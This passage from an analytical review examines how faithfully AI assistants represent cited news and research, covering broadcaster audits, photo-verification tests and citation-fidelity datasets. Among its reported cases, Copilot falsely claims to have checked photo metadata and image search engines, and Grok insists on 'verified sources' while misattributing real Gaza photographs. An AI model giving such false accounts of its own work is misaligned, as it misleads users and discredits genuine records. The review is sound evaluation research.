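Gemini's results raise the overall figures. Without them, the share of answers with significant sourcing issues falls from 31 to 18 per cent, and the share with any significant issue falls from 45 to about 34 per cent. Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors outside quotations, but 42 per cent of its answers linked to no specific page, and 54 per cent contained a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no RTVE link. A missing link makes an answer hard to verify but doesn't make it misleading, so the headline figure of 45 per cent partly reflects how one product displayed its sources.

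The choice of questions matters about as much as the choice of assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall rate would have been much lower if more of the questions had been like the World Cup one.

### False framing among the errors

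The study's examples include both plain errors and false framing, which need to be separated. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Gemini replied that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini's answer is a plain error, like the changed number in the migraine passage, because anyone who opens the cited page can see that it contradicts the answer.

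When Czech Radio asked about NATO, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". This was the opinion of the politician Alexandr Vondra, given in an interview that Copilot used as its source. A checker who searched the interview would find the claim there, but Copilot's answer did not attribute it to Vondra, so readers could not discount it as a politician's view.

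Satire causes a similar problem when an assistant repeats words from a source without saying they are satirical. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a comic radio segment as though it were news. Besides this false framing, Gemini altered the quotation and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Perplexity's answer about why people hate Tesla was otherwise factual but used a satirical column about the shame of arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla.

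When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked about the salute, Perplexity responded that GPB's site, 1tv.ge, had no information about Musk making one, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. The answer presented this reported lack of coverage as a denial by the site.

In the clearest case of misleading omission, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events of 2024. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of ChatGPT's sentence would conclude that climate change played a part in about 11 per cent of the disasters, but the figure was 86 per cent among those investigated.

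The word "analyzed" in that sentence is false, and a strict faithfulness check might catch it. But if ChatGPT had written that researchers recorded 219 disasters and found that climate change had intensified 25 of them, the sentence would have been true and entailed by the source, yet just as misleading.

The same organisations' companion guide, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into 38 "failure modes". The table shows how the toolkit classifies these cases and one more, in which Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006.

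| Case | Category in the toolkit | Is the claim in the cited source? |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs on fentanyl-related goods | Accuracy: lack of fidelity to sources | No, the source contradicts it |
| NATO's security guarantees | Opinion versus fact: opinion not signposted | Yes, as one politician's view |
| Satire reported as news | Sourcing: inappropriate category of source | Yes, as a joke |
| Silence read as denial | Accuracy: failure of reasoning or logic | No, the site had nothing on the subject |
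| 25 of 219 disasters | Context: omitted material detail | Nearly, but without the 29 |
| Vaccine trial in Oxford | Sourcing: out-of-date source | Yes, as news from 2006 |

The study counts false framing under several criteria, each of which also covers other problems. The vaccine answer is like an old photograph with a new caption, but the study counts it as a sourcing problem, along with Gemini's missing links. The NATO answer counts under opinion versus fact. The 14 per cent for context looks like the best estimate of misleading omission, but it includes answers that merely lacked detail. Copilot had the highest rate on that criterion, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to Copilot giving the shortest answers.

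The study's closest figure to a rate of misrepresented sources is 15 per cent, the share of answers referring to a broadcaster's material that introduced significant inaccuracies into it, including inaccurate quotations. This figure includes simple mistakes as well as distortions, and it excludes opinions presented as facts and omissions that left every remaining statement accurate. So none of these percentages is a rate of false framing, or a reliable upper or lower limit for one. To get a rate, researchers would have to recode the answers by what a reader would wrongly believe about each cited source. The journalists' written comments on each significant issue would be a useful starting point.

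The quotation figure mixes cases in the same way. When the BBC asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", which misquotes him or her but keeps much the same complaint. Perplexity made a more serious change when the German broadcaster ZDF asked about Türkiye. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity's version said they "remain unmet", turning a statement of principle into a finding against Türkiye. Song and colleagues' coders would probably have called only the second quotation contextomized. In another case, ChatGPT seems to have quoted the words correctly but named the wrong speaker, crediting President Zelensky with his economy minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair".

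A true claim can also misrepresent the source cited for it. ChatGPT's answer to the Swiss broadcaster SRF included the claim that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited an SRF article about the EU's reluctance to criticise Hungary. The EU may well have been reluctant and still raised concerns, so a fact-checker might pass the claim, but the citation would give readers the wrong idea of what SRF had reported.

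### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had already run a similar test alone, using 100 questions that the four assistants answered in December 2024. Owen (2025) reported that the BBC gave the assistants access to its website and asked them to use BBC articles where possible, and that BBC journalists with expertise in the topics reviewed the answers. According to PPC Land, 19 per cent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or invented.

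In that earlier round, 51 per cent of 362 answers had a significant issue, compared with 37 per cent of the BBC's 237 answers in the 2025 study. Significant context problems fell from 22 to 13 per cent, failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent, and accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. If each answer counts as an independent draw, the overall fall of 14 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be.

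The two rounds are not strictly comparable, though, and the EBU treats the difference only as a rough indication of direction. The December 2024 round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the 2025 round used only free versions, which probably hides some of the improvement. A change in the questions may exaggerate it. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant settling the questions further ahead, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants handle badly. The method and the BBC's definitions of the main statistics also differed slightly between rounds. The assistants probably improved over those six months, but the 14-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much.

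### Prompts and raters

The Canadian broadcaster CBC began its question about the Los Angeles fires with "Use CBC News sources where possible," an instruction few people include. Gemini credited its explanation to CBC three times, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the instruction by naming CBC without using it as a source. If so, some of the false attributions would disappear with an ordinary prompt. But the instruction may also have helped the assistants by pointing them towards professionally edited news, some of which they cannot normally open.

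The raters worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were citing, which helped them spot small distortions. Spain's RTVE noticed that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked preparation, a difference few outside raters would have caught. But the broadcasters also have an interest in the result. When the study came out, they were pressing regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information (EBU, 2025).

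The raters also applied their employers' standards of impartiality. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because readers might take "positive" for the broadcaster's own opinion. Germany's ARD objected to Gemini's statement that limiting the rise in global temperatures is crucial. These are fair complaints for a public broadcaster, but neither phrase obviously misleads readers about the climate or about a source, except perhaps about who holds the opinion.

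It is harder to establish how strictly the raters judged. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another, and the share with a significant issue in distinguishing opinion from fact ranged from 1 to 17 per cent. Differences in language and available sources explain some of this variation, but the EBU accepts that broadcasters probably also applied the scale differently, despite shared training materials. The study reports no kappa or other measure of agreement between raters. Each broadcaster's project team checked every significant issue its raters recorded. That would remove false alarms but would not find distortions the raters missed, and a missing fact is easy to overlook in an answer that reads well. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

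The models are also old. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time, and Gemini's ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By October 2025, when the study came out, OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5.

### Audits from 2026

In October 2025, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat its study on a rolling basis. Other organisations conducted the 2026 audits and addressed different questions, so their results don't extend the BBC's series.

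The most similar work is a benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. The repeated questions can show whether an error was persistent or a one-off, which the broadcasters' results could not, because each broadcaster had put a core question to each assistant only once in a given language.

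Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions that Full Fact tested. But models often presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer that patients pay for prescriptions, for example, would be right only for England. Someone in Glasgow who relied on an answer that dropped this qualification could misjudge what they were entitled to. The model may have misrepresented its source by broadening a page about England, or it may have cited a page that made the same mistake.

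Chatbots also did well in a test of foreign propaganda. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) calls the results surprisingly good. The results are encouraging for invented stories, which a search for fact checks can often expose, but they are weak evidence about genuine material with a misleading frame, where there may be no false story to look up.

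Also in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and rifts in the royal family. Several models gave it misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published on the claims, so a published correction was evidently not enough to fix the answers. NPR may have found better results because it asked about a state propaganda campaign, which attracts more debunking than a viral post does.

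For a study in May, Forum AI's researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. The other answers that failed did so only on bias or sourcing, so the headline figure depends heavily on which kinds of failure the auditor combines. Those other failures might include a good deal of false framing or very little.

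### Tracing a quotation or a photograph to its origin

Some audits ask the assistant to identify a source instead of describing its content. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. A Google search for any of the excerpts would have returned the original in the first three results. The tools got about six in ten queries wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) reports that they seldom declined to answer, invented links, and sometimes cited copies of an article instead of the original. The paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. The test doesn't measure how fairly the tools summarise articles,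 which automated citation audits come closer to measuring.

In August 2025, the Tow Center tested whether seven chatbots could verify photographs. It gave them ten pictures by professional photojournalists, showing news events of a kind that often attracts misinformation, and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5 per cent, correctly identified the place, date and photographer, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

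That standard is strict, since an answer that names the right event but the wrong photographer fails even though it would not mislead anyone about the event. The chatbots identified places more reliably than dates, and dates more reliably than photographers, so the share of answers that would put a picture in the wrong event must be well below 95 per cent.

The way the chatbots searched explains many of the failures. Most of them described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of running a reverse image search. The words fit many other pictures equally well. One version of ChatGPT mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, apparently because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Grok misidentified a photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods as Venice because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

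Copilot falsely claimed to have checked the metadata of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, searched for it on three image search engines and consulted copyright records. It then wrongly attributed the picture to a "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

Every chatbot also called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabeled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, and one reason given in its response was that a thorough search had not found the picture in reputable outlets. A user would read the chatbot's own failed search as evidence against the photographer.

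Newer models should do better if they run real reverse image searches, as GPT-5 occasionally did. If no earlier copy of an image exists online, investigators can only work from visible clues, and chatbots can help with that. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found in 2025 that some of OpenAI's models were better than Google Lens at identifying where photographs were taken. But progress was uneven. In one of Bellingcat's tests, GPT-5 Pro placed the Dutch beach of Noordwijk in France, while Google's AI Mode identified it correctly.

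### Genuine photographs that assistants moved elsewhere

Users of X can tag Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, under any post and ask whether a picture is real. In the summer of 2025, many did so with photographs of hunger in Gaza. AFP photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City on 2 August, but Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. When users objected, it replied that it based its answers on "verified sources". AFP (2025) reported that Grok later acknowledged the mistake but repeated it the next day. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also said a photograph of the famine in Gaza was from Yemen, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

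Grok made the same kind of error about other pictures:

- Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a girl among people reaching for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok described her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014, and named a Reuters photographer. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* quotes an answer dating the picture to 11 August, while EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* quotes one that says 10 August.
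- Jehad Alshrafi photographed a malnourished child in Gaza for the Associated Press in July 2025. Social media users claimed that the pictures came from Yemen in 2016, and Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake*, traced the claim to Grok's replies.

These cases reverse the usual pattern of out-of-context images, because the photographs were already circulating with true descriptions when Grok supplied false ones. People who wanted to dismiss the pictures then cited Grok as evidence, as AAP found with the picture of the girl. Caption benchmarks would count Grok's rejection of a true image-caption pair as one error among thousands, but here it helped to discredit a record of a real famine. The corrections didn't last, probably because an apology in one thread has no effect on the next.

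Fact-checkers write about the answers that go wrong, and nobody has published how many pictures Grok identified correctly in the same weeks, so the incidents show that the failure happens and can spread, but not how often it happens.

In March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and someone posted video of it on X as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv. When asked about the video, Grok repeated the false location, saying that it showed firefighters "tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building". Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok also insisted that a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated. A false claim that a photograph is AI-generated can be harder to rebut than one that names the wrong city. An older copy can prove that a picture is not new, but a new photograph has no older copies,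 so its defenders have to find the photographer or other pictures of the same scene.

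## Large-scale and fine-grained checks of citations

Some of the journalists who audited AI assistants needed several hours to check one answer. That pace is too slow for checking hundreds of thousands of citations, so researchers have used language models to compare each citing sentence with the page it cites. The results are easier to interpret when compared with those for human authors, who also misreport their sources.

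### How often people misquote their sources

Medical researchers have been checking each other's citations since the 1980s by reading the cited paper and deciding whether it supports the claim. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of references had some error of content. In 11.9 per cent the error was major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all, and in 11.5 per cent it was minor. In one major error found by a 1985 study, an article stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error from the same study, an article referred to "42 patients" when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

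*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updates the earlier estimate with 46 studies and puts the error rate at 16.9 per cent, including 8.0 per cent with major errors. The rate is lower than the earlier estimate because the counting method changed. An article cites each of its references about 1.56 times on average, and the update counts each use separately, estimating the number of uses where a study reported only the number of references. Twenty-five errors in 100 references then become 25 errors in 156 uses, or 16 per cent. Counted this way, the original 28 studies give 17.0 per cent. Accuracy did not improve over the four decades the studies cover.

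The rate of major errors is a better baseline for AI systems than the total error rate, which also counts minor errors and citations of a review article for a finding that first appeared elsewhere. Such citations can still represent the review accurately. In medical articles, most of them peer-reviewed, about one citation in twelve had a major error. The comparison with AI answers is still rough, because those answers cite web pages and a model usually checks the citations.

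### How CiteTrace traces a citation

The largest such check is CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verified Misguidance*. The title is their name for cases in which a model cites a real, accessible page that still misleads the user. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for a total of 11,200. They chose communities where a good answer takes expertise, where companies have something to sell, and where the answer affects a real decision. The subjects include medicine, law, personal finance and bicycle repair.
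2. They put each question to ten search-augmented models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity between 26 March and 9 April 2026. The prompt asked for an accurate answer but did not specify which sources to cite or how many. The models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations.
3. A crawler tried to download every cited page. It retrieved 58.3 per cent of the 396,670 distinct addresses, which covered 63.2 per cent of the citations.
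4. They discarded citations attached to code, tables or fragments too short to judge. This left 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a citing passage and the page it cites.
5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, classified each pair. Three scores from 1 to 5 follow from its labels, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure.

The first score measures whether the purpose of the page fits the question, and only 5.1 per cent of citations failed. A sales page cited for a simple fact scores 1, for example. The second measures whether that type of page is credible on its subject, and 27.1 per cent failed. A forum scores 5 on programming and a personal blog scores 4 on everyday matters, but both score 1 on medicine. For these two scores, the judge model only labels the question and the page, and a fixed table, which panels of experts reviewed, converts the labels into a score. The third score,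 for fidelity, measures whether the page supports the citing passage, and 30.6 per cent of citations failed.

Only the third score directly concerns false framing. A model that accurately reports a fitness blog's claims has relied on a poor source, but it has not misrepresented the blog.

The paper also defines verified misguidance in two ways. The abstract counts citations that fail on any of the three scores, while the appendix counts only those that fail on all three. Just 3,174 citations, or 0.42 per cent, meet the second definition. That is about the share expected if the three kinds of failure were unrelated (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271), so knowing that a page is unsuitable does little to predict whether the model has misreported it.

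### Five levels of fidelity

Most citation checks have two outcomes, supported or not supported. CiteTrace has five, which should make it possible to distinguish a claim that distorts its source from one that the source doesn't contain.

| Score | Label | Relation between the citing passage and the page | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
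| 4 | Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty or a narrower scope | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related material, but it concerns something else | 6.1% |
| 1 | Fabricated | The claim is not on the page at all | 24.5% |

The 30.6 per cent failure rate covers only the two lowest levels. Seo and colleagues draw the line there because a reader who opened the cited page could not verify claims at those levels. If amplified and contradicted citations are included, 38.8 per cent of citations depart from their sources. "Amplified" is the level closest to overgeneralization and dropped qualifications, so the 30.6 per cent rate excludes the distortions most relevant to false framing. The appendix also defines the middle levels inconsistently. A hedged claim presented as certain counts as "contradicted" in one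 place but as "amplified" in the judge's instructions.

"Fabricated" means only that the judge did not find the claim on the cited page, so a claim with this label can still be true. In one of the paper's worked examples, Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network called YOLO, but linked to a tutorial that doesn't give those details.

Another example is more debatable. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 per cent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The judge labelled the claim fabricated, and the researchers did not find "99.4%" on the page. But the CDC estimates on that page that 921,000 of 146.6 million infections ended in death, or 0.63 per cent, which implies the survival figure. GPT-5 also called death "a trivially narrow standard" for a significant illness, which is its own opinion,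 not the CDC's. A person checking the citation might reasonably accept the number but object to that phrase.

The judge is lenient in the opposite case, because its instructions count a passage as supported if it omits details through "natural summarization" or reports one valid aspect of a page that covers several. The migraine excerpt, which omits that the benefit disappeared, would therefore probably score 5. The 61.2 per cent of citations judged supported may include many misleading omissions, and CiteTrace has no category for them.

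### Faithful citations and suitable sources

The models that scored best on fidelity tended to cite less suitable pages. The table gives percentages of each model's citations, and the last two columns show the shares that went to official institutions and to blogs or social media.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Unsuitable sources | Official | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 30.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
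| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 11.8 | 34.5 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 32.9 |
| Sonar | 34.1 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5 | 24.8 | 19.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 41.8 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 13.0 |

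Seo and colleagues suspect that the providers' search systems largely determine this trade-off, since models from the same provider cite similar kinds of page. Blog posts that answer a question directly may also be easier to find than official pages that do, so a model that cites official pages would have more gaps to fill from memory. The paper doesn't test that explanation. The ten rows cover only five providers, so the trade-off is based on fewer than ten independent cases.

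The way the researchers collected the citing passages casts doubt on the top two rows. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker. For Anthropic, they took each citation's "cited_text" field. In one worked example, the supposed citing sentence from Claude Haiku, about exercise after giving blood, matches a fitness company's blog word for word. If this field usually holds an excerpt from the page rather than the model's own sentence, the judge was comparing pages with themselves, and the Claude models' low failure rates are poor evidence of how faithfully they write. The trade-off still appears among the other eight models.

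The two-sentence window could bias the results the other way, by raising the failure rate. The researchers call it conservative because it won't miss the cited claim, but if the citation marker applies only to the second sentence, the judge may penalise the model for a first sentence that it never attributed to the page.

They also describe all their failure rates as lower bounds, because the crawler failed most often on forums and blogs. The argument is fair for suitability, although a quarter of the failed addresses were PDFs and other documents, including many research and official sources. It is much weaker for fidelity, since there is no clear reason for models to misreport the missing pages more often. The crawler also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so an accurate claim from near the end of a long report could look fabricated.

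The paper's claim that provider differences explain 88 to 96 per cent of the variance in citation quality needs a similar qualification. Those figures cover only the variance between the models' average scores. Individual citations vary far more than those averages, and the choice of model accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in their fidelity. Knowing which company's assistant wrote an answer is therefore little help in judging whether a particular citation is sound.

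Comparing only models' answers can miss large differences in the fidelity of their citations. On one question in the dataset, all ten models correctly reported that ordinary fish oil contains almost no vitamin A. The judge failed none of the Claude models' citations for this claim on fidelity, but failed at least 80 per cent of those from Google's and Perplexity's models.

### From failed citations to affected answers

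An answer with many citations has many chances to include a bad one. If each citation fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, and an answer has *n* citations, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *f* was 0.131 and *n* averaged 12.7. The formula gives 1 − 0.869^12.7, or about 83 per cent of answers, but the observed rate was 62.9 per cent. The formula overestimates the rate for all ten models, by between 7 and 28 percentage points, for two reasons.

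Failed citations cluster within answers. A model may rely on a page that doesn't support its answer and cite it five times, which produces five failed citations but only one affected answer. If the citations in each answer either all passed or all failed, 13.1 per cent of answers would be affected.

The other cause is that answers have unequal numbers of citations. Suppose half of Claude Sonnet's answers had 2 citations and half had 23.4, keeping the average at 12.7. If failures were independent, about 24 per cent of the answers with few citations and 96 per cent of those with many would contain at least one failure, or about 60 per cent overall. Adding citations to an answer that already has 20 hardly raises its chance of containing a failure, while removing them from an answer with few lowers that chance a lot. In this invented case, unequal counts alone bring the estimate below the observed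 figure. The published averages don't show how much each cause contributed, but the released dataset should make it possible to find out.

An answer with more citations has more chances to contain a fidelity failure, so the share of affected answers is a bad way to compare how faithfully models cite. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had almost the same failure rate per citation, but 62.9 per cent of Sonnet's answers contained a failure, compared with 35.6 per cent of Haiku's. This was mainly because Haiku gave fewer citations, averaging 5.3 per answer.

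According to the paper's abstract, "up to 96%" of users encounter at least one structurally misleading citation, but the introduction gives the maximum as 90 per cent. The detailed results support the higher number: the rates range from 71.3 per cent for Claude Haiku to 96.1 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning. These are percentages of answers, not users, and an answer counts if any citation fails on any of the three scores. An answer with twelve accurate citations of medical journals and one accurate citation of a health blog would count. The figures are not comparable with the 31 per cent of answers that broadcasters' journalists marked for serious sourcing problems, because the journalists judged each answer as a whole.

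### Naming what is wrong with a citation

CiteTrace covers a huge number of citations but rates them on a fairly coarse scale. VeriCite, from November 2026, has only 1,453 citations but labels each error more precisely. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built it mostly from machine-learning papers and describe it in *How Are Citations Wrong?* For one part, they took distorted citations from an earlier dataset and classified them by type of error. For the rest, they started with questions and answers about published papers, rewrote each answer as a sentence that cited the paper correctly, and then distorted the sentence. They also wrote an explanation of each error.

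Each model received the citing sentence, the relevant passage from the source and a definition of every error type. It had to identify the error or label the citation correct. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the models with reasoning on and off. Eight models were tested with reasoning on but only seven with it off, because GPT-6.1-sol has no setting to disable it.

| Category | What the citing sentence does | Citations | F1, reasoning on | F1, reasoning off |
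|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees with the passage | 504 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.69–0.80 |
| No evidence | Makes a claim that the source never makes | 431 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Entity error | Changes a name, place or similar detail | 116 | 0.39–0.55 | 0.29–0.49 |
| Opposite | Reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Numeric error | Changes a key number | 85 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.54–0.77 |
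| Overgeneralization | Broadens a specific finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 | 0.03–0.33 |
| Over-specific | Narrows a general finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.00–0.23 |
| Tortured phrase | Replaces a standard term with an odd one | 47 | 0.26–0.82 | 0.00–0.55 |
| Partial evidence | Adds an unsupported claim to a supported one | 25 | 0.19–0.43 | 0.06–0.23 |
| Other | Fits none of these types | 18 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.07 |

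Across all ten categories, macro-F1 was between 47 and 60 per cent with reasoning on. The largest open-weight Qwen scored highest, at 60.1, just ahead of GPT-6.1-sol at 59.1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 47.3 and was the only model that did slightly worse with reasoning on than off. The models were good at detecting claims that were missing from the source altogether, but poor at recognising real findings that the writer had stretched, narrowed or combined with something else. The scores for partial evidence are especially uncertain because they are based on only 25 examples.

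The task is hard partly because the error categories are difficult to tell apart. Two annotators independently relabelled small samples of the distorted citations, 15 from one part of the dataset and 49 from the other, and reached kappas of 0.76 and 0.63 respectively. Even people who know the definitions sometimes disagree about which error a sentence contains, so no model should be expected to score close to 100.

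Liu and colleagues also merged the nine error types and scored the same predictions as either correct or incorrect. They report a macro-F1 above 89 per cent for every model, which would mean that models can detect a wrong citation even if they can't identify the type of error. But this result is inconsistent with the scores in the table. Merging the error types leaves the F1 for "correct" unchanged, at 0.78 to 0.86 with reasoning on. Even if the F1 for "incorrect" were perfect, the average of the two would be at most 89 to 93 per cent, depending on the model. The reported figures range from 91.8 to 96.7 per cent, and each is above the maximum possible for that model. At least one set of numbers must be wrong. If the category scores are right, the models confused good and bad citations considerably more often than the paper reports.

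### Errors that models repair before judging

Part of the problem is that models sometimes correct an error in the citing sentence as they reason, then judge the corrected version. One citing sentence in VeriCite refers to "device learning" where the source has "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus called this "a minor typo" and declared the citation correct. Another sentence claimed that a new dataset had 300 more annotations than an older one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked out from the source that the difference was 278, but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation".

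Both verdicts are understandable. A human reader would probably work out "device learning" from its context, and many editors would let "300" stand for "about 300". The low scores partly reflect a stricter standard than most readers would apply. Silently correcting errors is more worrying in a system that checks citations automatically, because the errors stay in the text. A model that read "the drug cuts migraine days" as charitably would fill in the missing trial of 48 women, then approve the sentence even though it doesn't tell the reader about the trial or its size.

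Models can also be too strict. One correct citation described a dataset as containing "user questions". Its source only implied this, by describing a program that classifies what users want. GPT-6.1-sol marked the citation as having only partial evidence. Three of the eight models accepted the citation, and five reported some error.

VeriCite is easier than real checking because it gives the model the right passage from the source, which in practice the model would first have to find in a long paper. Annotators also made the errors to fit the categories, so their frequencies don't show how often each error occurs in published work. However, Liu and colleagues found at least one naturally occurring example of every type except "other".

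The best of these natural examples concerns focus groups. A review counted how many focus groups other studies used and found a median of five and a range from 1 to 96. A later study used three focus groups and described this as the number "recommended" in recent studies, citing the review, which had made no recommendation. The team behind the review later examined 205 articles that had cited it and found that 50.7 per cent had turned its description into advice. The review is genuine and those articles may quote its numbers accurately, but their readers would be misled about what it concluded.

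### Are partial distortions really rare?

In CiteTrace, only 14.3 per cent of citations fell into the three middle levels of fidelity. Seo and colleagues conclude that models tend either to report a source properly or to ignore it, with little distortion in between. VeriCite gives good reason to doubt this conclusion. One small model judged every pair in CiteTrace, and the middle levels require the distinctions that are hardest for models.

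VeriCite did not test GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning mode, but it did test newer models with reasoning off, a closer comparison than with it on. Their F1 for overgeneralization ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. A judge with that weakness would label many amplified claims "supported" or "fabricated", so the results would show two large groups with little between them even if partial distortions were common.

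Seo and colleagues' own validation is more reassuring. Three people labelled 200 citations, and the judge's fidelity labels agreed with the majority view with a kappa of 0.86. The sample deliberately included 60 citations from the middle levels, which the researchers must have identified from the judge's labels, so it is a better test of whether the distortions the judge flagged were real than of how many it missed. The judge had marked about 100 of the sampled citations as supported. If just five of those were actually amplified, and the same proportion held across the dataset, the amplified share would rise from 7.1 to about 10 per cent. A proper correction would need the judge's error rate at each level.

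VeriCite may also make the judge seem weaker than it is. Its models had to choose among ten categories, several of them similar, while the judge had five and worked in two steps, first classifying the passage as supported, distorted or fabricated. VeriCite's annotators also tried to write plausible distortions, and some real ones may be more obvious.

Other evidence suggests that partial distortion is common. In the human baseline, minor errors were about as frequent as major ones. Singha Roy and colleagues also found overstated conclusions in every system's research reports. Their rates are for whole conclusions rather than single citations, so they can't replace CiteTrace's. However, their method included a search for limiting evidence, and GPT-4o-mini was not instructed to look for any. CiteTrace's figure of 7.1 per cent for amplified claims is therefore probably an undercount. Having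 people relabel a few thousand randomly chosen "supported" citations would give a much better estimate.

### Real studies behind false health claims

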